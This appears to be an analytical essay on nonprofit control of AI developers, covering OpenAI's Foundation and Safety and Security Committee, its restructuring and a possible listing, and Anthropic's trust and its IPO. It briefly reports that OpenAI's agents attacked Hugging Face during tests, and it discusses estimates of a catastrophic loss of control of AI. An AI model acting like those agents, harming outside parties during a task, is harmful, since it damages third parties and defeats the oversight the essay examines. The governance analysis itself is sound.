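Part-time directors depend on other people to notice problems, and the status of some of OpenAI's channels for this is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

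Employees can also write to the committee directly. Three safety researchers did so in autumn 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms for working with outsiders. The letter gives only their side, and the company may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But whatever the reasons were, the committee will hear less if other researchers now keep quiet.

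Outside assessors might make up for some of this. In November OpenAI began placing staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers. The assessors' findings would be most useful to the SSC if they reached it directly, not through the managers whose work they concern.

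### Independence and staff

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. Directors who sit on both boards learn more about the business than outsiders would, but they also have to judge, on behalf of the charity, decisions they helped make for the company.

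The SSC has the same problem. In November 2025 it had four members, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. If Christiano's arrival is the only change since then, only two of its five members serve the Foundation alone. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (2025) described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, though Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee does not always do so.

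Directors' business interests add to the concern. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, gives several examples. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four SSC members in 2025, owned part of the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this shows that anyone approved an unsafe model to protect an investment. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

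The Foundation's wealth might also influence its decisions. Not For Private Gain worried in its November 2025 statement that the warrant, which pays out only after a tenfold rise in the share price, could bias the SSC towards speed. Committee members would not receive the money themselves, and they are not legally allowed to consider it when deciding on safety. But a delay that lowered the company's value would also shrink the Foundation's budget for its charitable work, and directors may find that hard to ignore. A charity that controlled a developer but held no shares in it would not have this conflict.

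Christiano's appointment is the clearest improvement so far. While working at OpenAI, he helped invent a standard method for training language models with human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre on AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he roughly estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with these views has good reason to use the committee's powers, but he is only one member, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

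His appointment also met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the "bare minimum" and said it might be a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. Both may be true, but what the committee does now matters more than the motive for appointing him.

The SSC's members all work part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a fair description of who does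 the research, but it would be worrying if the company also checks its own work.

The Foundation can afford to fix this. It could ask the company for staff, but they would still depend on the company for their careers, so the Foundation would do better to hire its own. Ten full-time experts at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the Foundation's stake, which is worth over $100 billion. The Foundation apparently hasn't spent even this much, which suggests that it lacks will or attention rather than money.

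### The missing mission report

The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. The company had not published one by September, when Not For Private Gain set out what the report should contain, and still appears not to have done so by early December.

A useful report would include the dates of the SSC's delays and the reasons for them, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and its budget and staff. OpenAI might reasonably withhold details that would help attackers or competitors, but it could publish most of this information without them. Until it does, the public has to rely mainly on testimony from a lawsuit against OpenAI.

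### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not decided on the timing and said "it may be a while". OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

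The memorandum has no clause about a listing. Its terms stay in force unless both California and the Foundation agree in writing to end them, so a listing would not cancel the Foundation's rights by itself. But companies often rewrite their charters when they go public, and the Foundation's control over releases depends on four rights surviving any such changes:

| Right | Where it is written | What it would take to weaken it |
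|---|---|---|
| To appoint and remove the company's directors | The company's charter, through the Class N shares | The Foundation's written approval, after 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
| To have directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's charter | The Foundation's written approval |
| The SSC's approval right | An unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company | Not public, but the attorney general must receive any material amendment |
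| The SSC's power to halt a release | The SSC's authority from the Foundation's board, confirmed in the memorandum | Advance notice to the attorney general for material changes; abolishing it would breach the memorandum |

The Foundation's board could block a change to the first two rights by withholding its approval. But most of its members would also take part in the listing as directors of the company. The attorneys general are the main outside check. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that all these powers will survive and to publish any approval the Foundation gives.

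Even if the Foundation keeps all its rights after a stock market listing, the listing could weaken its position by diluting its common stock. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation's shares help it block a removal. When it owns 26% of the common stock, a removal it opposes needs the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. If new share issues cut its holding to 15%, about 78% would be enough. Shareholders could then more easily remove directors for supporting an expensive delay, although the Foundation alone would still choose the replacements.

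Public investors would also see the cost of a delay immediately in the share price. But American companies that go public normally have to publish their charters and material contracts, so the listing might finally reveal what the SSC's approval right covers, including whether the SSC can stop a test.

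## Why the right to decide may not settle the decision

The argument against selling control assumes that control gives a charity a say in a developer's decisions. But the right to decide may be worth little in practice if managers know far more than the board, or if the board backs down when staff and investors resist. A charity in that position has less to lose by selling.

### Formal and real authority

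In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, which is effective power over the outcome.

In their model, a board has the right to choose among several projects, and a manager can recommend one. Some projects would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without looking into them. The board has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the manager has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra work is a burden.

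A board that understands the projects picks its favourite. If only the manager understands them, the board accepts the manager's recommendation, because a random choice could be disastrous and the manager's favourite is probably decent. If neither understands them, no project goes ahead. The board therefore makes the real choice with probability *E*, the chance that it understands the projects. The manager makes it with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *e* is the chance that the manager understands them.

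Suppose a board examines a fifth of proposals closely enough to form its own view, and managers understand nine-tenths of proposals. The board in effect decides 20% of them and the managers decide 72%, which is nine-tenths of the other 80%, although the board has formal authority over all of them.

How much this matters depends on how much the board and the manager agree. Not counting its effort, the board can expect a benefit of *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *B* is the value to the board of its favourite project and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value it gets from the manager's favourite. When *α* is close to 1, an ignorant board loses little. A charity and its company's managers probably agree about most decisions, but they are likely to disagree about delaying a valuable model, and an ignorant board then loses much more.

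The theoretical model fits release decisions imperfectly. A committee with a veto doesn't have to accept a recommendation it doesn't understand. It can withhold approval until managers explain the AI model, as OpenAI's SSC did when it asked for more information. Managers who want to launch on time then have a good reason to keep the committee informed. But this works only if the committee knows a launch is coming.

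OpenAI's directors have not always known what the company was doing. Helen Toner, who was on the nonprofit's board when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that an OpenAI director heard about it from an employee, not from Altman.

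The nonprofit had full control of the business at the time, so it could have forbidden either launch. In defence of OpenAI's managers, ChatGPT was a new way to use a kind of model the company already offered, and few people there expected it to attract much attention. But this also means managers were deciding which launches were important enough to mention.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule that decision, but it has to rely mostly on evidence that the company's staff have gathered.

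### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. No investor had a vote, so the board had full formal authority, but four days later it agreed to take Altman back.

Many OpenAI employees owned stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. The board's dismissal of Altman put that sale in doubt, and people with shares to sell had a lot to lose if the company fell apart. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Money was surely not their only motive. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had given little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid"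 with it. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and OpenAI's employees wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Microsoft already had the computers to run OpenAI's technology and a licence to use it, so the employees could expect to continue their work there.

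The nonprofit had only about $19 million in assets, so it could not offer to buy the employees' shares at the planned price or recruit a new workforce.

The board could have held out anyway. According to the employees' letter, directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That is true in principle, since a charity that wants AGI to benefit humanity might prefer no OpenAI to a reckless one. But Microsoft, which had no vote, could afford to hire OpenAI's staff. After it offered to do so, destroying OpenAI would have moved them to a company over which the nonprofit had no rights, which made the board's strongest threat useless.

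A richer nonprofit might still have lost. It could have guaranteed the share sale, which would have removed one reason for employees to leave. But it could not have matched Microsoft's computing power, and money would not have changed the minds of employees who simply wanted Altman back. Careful preparation might have helped more and cost much less. A board with its own lawyers and staff could have documented its reasons and explained them to employees and investors on the first day.

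The episode is weaker evidence about delaying a release than about dismissing a chief executive. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Delaying a model by a month also threatens employees' wealth far less than losing their chief executive and perhaps their company. The SSC's chair says the committee has delayed models without pushback.

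But a board also relies on its power to dismiss managers to enforce its smaller powers. If a chief executive ignored an order to halt a release, the board's last resort, apart from going to court, would be dismissal. Managers who doubt that a board would dismiss a chief executive again have less reason to obey it. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, lost their board seats, which may discourage their successors from doing the same.

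Investors can put pressure on a charity even without a crisis. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements. The Foundation would then have to weigh its rights against money that the company badly wanted.

### Anthropic's trust has votes and no wealth

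Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a useful comparison, because it has power over a developer but no money at stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed in October for its stock-market listing, describes five classes of shares. (Its Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's shares of the same name.)

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
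|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Yes |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| **T** | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

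The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders' Class F share normally elects the other three. If the co-founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes. Class F lapses once the number of co-founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, whereas Class T has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg reported.

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported, however, that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it mentioned only a right to notice of certain actions that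 could significantly alter the company or its business. Those actions might include a merger, but are less likely to include an ordinary model release.

It is also unclear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the company's board. OpenAI's SSC can order the company to delay a release, but Anthropic's trustees would probably have to persuade the managers or directors to stop one, or replace directors and wait for the new ones to act.

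### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that limit the trust's power by letting sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust's power grew, but Anthropic did not say how large they were. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong published a few weeks before the prospectus, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

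Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the trust tried to restrain the chief executive, outside investors alone would therefore be unable to overrule it, but a chief executive with the workforce behind him could. OpenAI was in roughly this situation in November 2023, though its employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's might be able to win by voting.

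The listing shifted power from investors to the co-founders. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The co-founders' voting share now normally decides all three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, and that the purpose was to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The trust kept its right to elect the majority.

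The trust's control of most board seats also helped Anthropic avoid an ordinary check on managers. Because of that control, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

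Public investors paid about $93.5 billion for almost no influence. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The prospectus had warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

Anthropic also put about 847 million non-voting shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable and other mission-related spending. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The OpenAI Foundation holds both money and control, whereas Anthropic has divided them between the fund and a separate trust. The trustees therefore avoid the Foundation's conflict of interest over expensive delays, but they can't use the fund's shares to pay for independent advice unless Anthropic arranges it.

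### Has the trust affected a release?

The trust's influence depends heavily on its members and on the directors they choose. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who were to elect their successors. By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was the only original trustee left. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

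These trustees are capable, but none is mainly known for work on keeping AI systems under control. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, made this criticism before Stubbs joined, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who does have that background, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees who can't assess a model's risks themselves have a low *E*, even if their judgment is good in other fields.

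The trust has also been slow to use its formal power. Jay Kreps, a director it had appointed, stepped down in May 2026. According to loops, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the seat was still vacant on October 7. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. So for more than four months, the trust's directors were not a majority of the board, even though the trust had the right to elect one.

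The most promising evidence of the trustees' influence is the limited rollout of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access to selected companies and organisations to let them repair their own systems first. Kahn writes that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they may well have discussed this one. But managers announced the decision and gave their own reasons, and it is unclear whether the trustees' advice changed anything.

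Anthropic has also held back a model without help from the trust. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The trust could not yet elect any directors. The managers were evidently willing to wait on their own, which makes it harder to credit the trust with the caution over Mythos.

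A clearer test would be a dispute in which Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model and directors elected by the trust stopped them. No such dispute seems to have become public. The board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Both are trust appointees, according to loops. If the trust affects releases, that committee is a likely route.

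### When rivals do not wait

Even a board with real authority controls only its own company. Anthropic was holding Claude back when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed.

When a developer delays a model, it keeps the new capability from the public at most until a rival releases a comparable one. If the rival releases its model two months after the planned launch date, a six-month delay keeps the capability from the public for only two months. During the other four, the developer loses revenue and users without keeping the capability from anyone.

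OpenAI's GPT-2 shows how small *r* can be. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of this language model for fear of misuse. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the original in November. Frontier models now cost far too much for two students to copy, but several rich companies are competing to build them.

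Competition can also make a board less willing to block a risky model. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI development, and Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. A director who believes that slowing down means losing to rivals may approve a risky model for the sake of the mission, even if managers never appeal to profit, because a company that falls behind can't do much to make AI safer.

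However, the calculation applies only to harms that any comparable model would make possible, such as criminals using AI to break into computers, and not to harm that one company's own system causes. If OpenAI had stopped its tests before its agents attacked Hugging Face, the attack would not have happened, whatever Google or Anthropic was doing.

The same is true of losing control of a powerful system. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 7.8% if one developer stops. A charity that controls one of the five could therefore remove roughly a fifth of the danger by stopping it, provided the others don't take on more risk as a result. That reduction is worthwhile, but far smaller than what the charity in the Manhattan Project example could have achieved.

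Short delays can also give defenders time. Two months may be enough to repair important software if its maintainers get the model before attackers do, which was the idea behind the Mythos rollout. The same delay would help much less against a new biological weapon if countermeasures took years to develop. A charity could make such delays more productive by paying for repairs that maintainers can't afford.

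One developer's caution might also set an example for others, though there isn't much evidence that it does. If the developer publishes its reasons for waiting, regulators and rivals' employees can ask why other companies haven't done the same. This can't work in secret, so the SSC's unexplained delays can hardly have influenced OpenAI's competitors.

Control may be most useful in negotiating common rules. A board can promise that its company will hold back a model if its rivals do the same, and can order the company to keep that promise. A grantmaker can fund research and lobbying for the same rule, but it has no model of its own to hold back. Managers may welcome a deal with rivals, because their company could lose customers if it waited alone.

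### What it costs to use control

Most of what a board needs to turn formal authority into real authority costs little by the standards of AI companies. It needs its own expert staff, notice of every launch and serious test, direct contact with the researchers who run them, and lawyers who can prepare for a confrontation. Tens of millions of dollars a year would probably cover all of this, though Anthropic's trust would need a guarantee that managers couldn't cut the budget.

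More money would be less help to a board facing a staff revolt like the one in November 2023. A charity might reassure employees about their shares, but it can't outbid Microsoft or Google for a whole workforce. It would do better to win over enough of the staff before a crisis by explaining what would make it stop a release and why.

Control depends on having some money, but it doesn't require an endowment of $100 billion. A charity that sold its votes to pay for better oversight would lose the power that made the oversight useful. The case for selling is stronger if the directors know they would give way whenever the staff and investors objected, because they would have little real authority to lose. Even then, future directors might have used the votes better.

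## What a sale price measures and what it leaves out

A charity that sells control of an AI developer must price that control, and analysts usually start from the control premium buyers pay in ordinary company sales.

### How economists estimate the value of control

When a large owner privately sells a controlling block of shares, the buyer often pays more per share than the price on the stock exchange. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, used this difference to estimate what control is worth. They took the exchange price after the market had learned of the sale, so it already included any improvement that investors expected from the new owner. The remaining difference is the value of whatever the new owner gets and other shareholders do not. As a fraction of the company's total share value, it is roughly:

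*s* × (*C* − *M*) / *M*

Here *s* is the block's fraction of the company's shares, *C* is the price per share paid for the block, and *M* is the market price per share after the announcement. In January 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, and the market price after the announcement was 363 shekels. They paid 40% more than the market price. Multiplying that by 53% gives 21%, so control was worth about a fifth of the market value of all the company's shares.

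Dyck and Zingales collected 412 such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. On average, control was worth 14% of share value if each country counts equally, and 10% if each sale does. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because control of a failing company can lose its owner money and damage their reputation. The American average was only 1.8%, or 3.5% after an adjustment for how buyers and sellers split the gains. The published version, *Private benefits of control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004), used 393 sales and found the same overall average.

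These buyers are paying for what economists call the private benefits of control. A controlling owner might have the company buy supplies at slightly inflated prices from another firm they own, or personally take up a business opportunity they learned about through the company. Some also enjoy being in charge. These benefits tend to be smaller where courts, tax authorities and newspapers watch companies closely. A low premium therefore suggests that controlling owners have trouble enriching themselves, but their decisions may still matter a great deal to the public. Dyck and Zingales deliberately made no claim about whether private benefits are good or bad for society.

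Other economists compare two classes of shares in the same company that carry different numbers of votes. A small investor who buys a voting share doesn't get control, but may be able to sell the vote at a high price if rivals later compete to take over the company. *The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) used this method on 661 companies in 18 countries, adjusting for the chance of a takeover and for differences in dividends and ease of trading. Control was worth close to half of a company's market value in South Korea and close to nothing in Finland. For the United States, McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights* gives Nenova's figure as 2.0%, close to Dyck and Zingales's estimate.

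The two methods often disagree, though. An earlier version of Nenova's study put control at 23% of share value in both Australia and Brazil, while Dyck and Zingales found 2% in Australia and 65% in Brazil. Bigelli and Croci calculated the average value of a vote in Italian companies in three ways and got 1%, 20% and 46%. The estimates are also old, and *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) found that private benefits had fallen significantly by 2007. Applying any of these percentages to OpenAI would be rash, because it was not listed on a stock exchange and a charity controlled it.

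### Why harm to the public does not raise the price

In Dyck and Zingales's model, the price of a controlling block falls between its value to the seller and its value to the buyer. A charity can count harm to the public as part of what control is worth to it, and so demand a higher price, but it can't make the buyer pay more than control is worth to them. If the harm is large enough, no price suits both sides and the charity should keep control.

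Suppose a charity can veto releases at an AI developer and expects to veto one model. Releasing it would earn the company's owners $500 million and give users benefits worth $300 million more than they pay. The release also has a 5% chance of enabling cyberattacks that would cost hospitals and banks $40 billion, none of which the company would have to pay. The expected cost of the attacks is $2 billion, so people outside the company would lose $1.7 billion on average.

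The owners would pay at most $500 million to remove the veto. If the charity accepts, it has to do $1.7 billion worth of good with $500 million to break even. A very effective charity might manage that, but the price is no evidence that it can, because the owners would offer the same amount if the model were perfectly safe.

Legal liability would make the owners take some of the harm into account. If courts made the company pay a quarter of the damage, its expected bill would be $500 million. The release would no longer be profitable, so the owners would have no reason to pay for the right to make it. Liability therefore lowers the price of control, although it also makes control less necessary. Liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them.

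The price can also be higher than control is worth to the charity's mission. If the chance of an attack were 0.1%, the expected damage would be $40 million, much less than the benefit to users. Vetoing this release would then be a mistake, so a charity that meant to veto it would do better to take the $500 million.

### What buyers offered for OpenAI's nonprofit

In September 2024, just after OpenAI's plan to remove its nonprofit's control became public, Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general that control premiums normally run from 20% to 30% of a company's value. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of about $150 billion, so control would be worth at least $30 billion.

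Dyck and Zingales's adjusted American figure would give only about $5 billion. Much of the gap arises because the two percentages measure different things. The larger percentage is typical of takeovers of whole companies, where the premium is measured against the share price before the bid and includes the value of improvements the buyer hopes to make. Public Citizen argued that even 30% might be too low for OpenAI, because its new controllers would turn a mission-driven company into one that maximised profit. This is a good argument as far as price goes, since investors gain more from removing a charity from control if it would have cost them a lot of profit.

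Investors seemed to care about the restructuring. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that in October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that it would repay them with 9% interest if it didn't restructure within two years. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on raising money, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

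The nonprofit owned two valuable things, its control and its claim on profits above the investors' caps, and the reported prices did not separate them. Transformer described a planned stake of about $37.5 billion, roughly 24% of a company worth $157 billion. If the claim on profits alone was worth that much, the nonprofit would have been giving up control for nothing. The experts Transformer interviewed disagreed about whether that was legal. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, saw no obligation to pay for control separately. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control.

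In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company, and promised to match any higher bid. Altman rejected the offer immediately. The table compares it with OpenAI's plans.

| Proposal | Payment | Control after the deal | Claim on profits above the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's original plan** | Reports of $30–40 billion, in shares | Investors and managers | Removed |
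| **Musk's bid** | $97.4 billion | Musk's group | Sold to Musk's group |
| **Final deal, October 2025** | Shares worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant | The nonprofit, in a narrower form | Removed |

Musk's offer made the original plan look cheap, but it doesn't cleanly measure what control was worth. Musk ran xAI, a competing developer, and could gain from owning OpenAI or just disrupting it. That gain is the kind of private benefit of control that Dyck and Zingales describe, and it does nothing for the mission. Musk could also have made the offer mainly to raise the price that OpenAI's investors would have to pay.

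OpenAI's board still had good reason to refuse. A charity that wants AI to be safe should care who controls the company, and it might well think a lower offer from someone else would serve the mission better. But a board that gives this reason can't defend selling control to investors just by saying the price is fair. It would also have to explain why the mission would be safe if those investors had control.

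The final payment looks far better than the $37.5 billion first reported, mainly because OpenAI had become more valuable. The nonprofit's share rose only slightly, from about 24% to 26%, but the company was now worth $500 billion.

### The profits above the caps

Before the deal, the nonprofit was entitled to all returns above the investors' caps, which were lower for later investors than for the first. In 2019 Brockman said that if the company succeeded, it would return "all but a fraction" of the value it created to the world.

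This claim would be worthless if OpenAI were only moderately successful, and worth trillions if it came to dominate the economy. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps would let investors take about $272 billion in total. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thought that figure was probably too low. The table below applies Levine's figure to three invented outcomes. It leaves out the warrant and the small ordinary stake that the nonprofit held before the deal.

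| Total profits paid out | Chance | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 90% | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | 9% | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| **Average** | | **$163 billion** | **$96 billion** |

The old claim looks much better here, but 60% of its value comes from the 1% chance of an enormous success. If that chance is zero and the poorest outcome is slightly more likely instead, the old claim is worth $66 billion and the new stake $71 billion. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about which is worth more because one gives a $10 trillion outcome a 1% chance and the other gives it none, and nobody has the data to settle that.

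This helps explain why the critics' estimates differ so much. Shortly before the deal, Mowshowitz argued that a fair one would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company, as Transformer reported. By that standard, the nonprofit lost at least $120 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. After the deal, Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. The last figure makes sense only if investors were badly undervaluing OpenAI, because all the shares the nonprofit did not receive were worth only $370 billion at the company's valuation at the time.

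Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz called it "deeply silly" to base a valuation on this number, partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less when there are so many. But he argued that most of the money OpenAI might make would come from futures in which its profits passed $1 trillion.

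The nonprofit's claim may have been smaller than these critics assumed. OpenAI reported in a tax filing that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, and Chan Loui inferred that it was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. That share would have been worth at most $78.5 billion in 2024. A limit of half is hard to reconcile with a right to everything above the caps, unless the filing reflected only the profits OpenAI expected fairly soon. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the terms.

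The warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit lost, and OpenAI says it brings more shares the further the price rises. But the warrant requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion even if OpenAI issued no new shares. By Levine's estimate, the nonprofit's old claim would have started to pay once profits passed $272 billion. The Foundation also can't collect until about 2040, which is late for a charity that expects AGI within a few years. Rights to further shares made up $26.8 billion of the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

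### A smaller share of a richer company

If OpenAI was right that it could not raise enough capital on the old terms, the nonprofit's old claim was worth less than it looked. A charity is better off with 26% of a company worth $500 billion than with half of one worth $200 billion. If half was the fair share, the nonprofit gained only if removing the caps nearly doubled the company's value.

Half of the $40 billion that SoftBank had committed depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the caps, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn* reports that in March 2026 the company announced $122 billion in new commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its holding would have fallen from 26% to about 22% but been worth about $190 billion.

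That is a large gain, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have been worth under other terms. New investors may well have refused caps on their profits. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares without lifting the caps on people who had invested years earlier. He thought those earlier investors were unlikely to demand their money back, since they had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion and their stakes had since more than doubled. The reply is persuasive unless those investors could block new fundraising, as Microsoft perhaps could. In that case the nonprofit may have had to pay them something, though not necessarily this much.

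### The same people on both sides

A fair price normally comes from a seller who wants more and a buyer who wants to pay less. OpenAI's nonprofit board governed both the charity and the business, and nearly all its members later joined the new company's board. Microsoft and the other investors bargained for themselves, but the people bargaining for the charity also needed those investors to keep funding the company.

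Chan Loui told Transformer in 2024 that the directors who might have defended the nonprofit had left and that those who remained were thought to be friendly to Altman. In a better process, the charity would have had its own valuation experts and lawyers to negotiate against those of the company and its investors. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the board, which approved the terms unanimously. Advisers can tell a board whether an offer is reasonable, but they can't make it willing to reject one. The nonprofit could have bargained hard, because investors badly wanted the caps removed.

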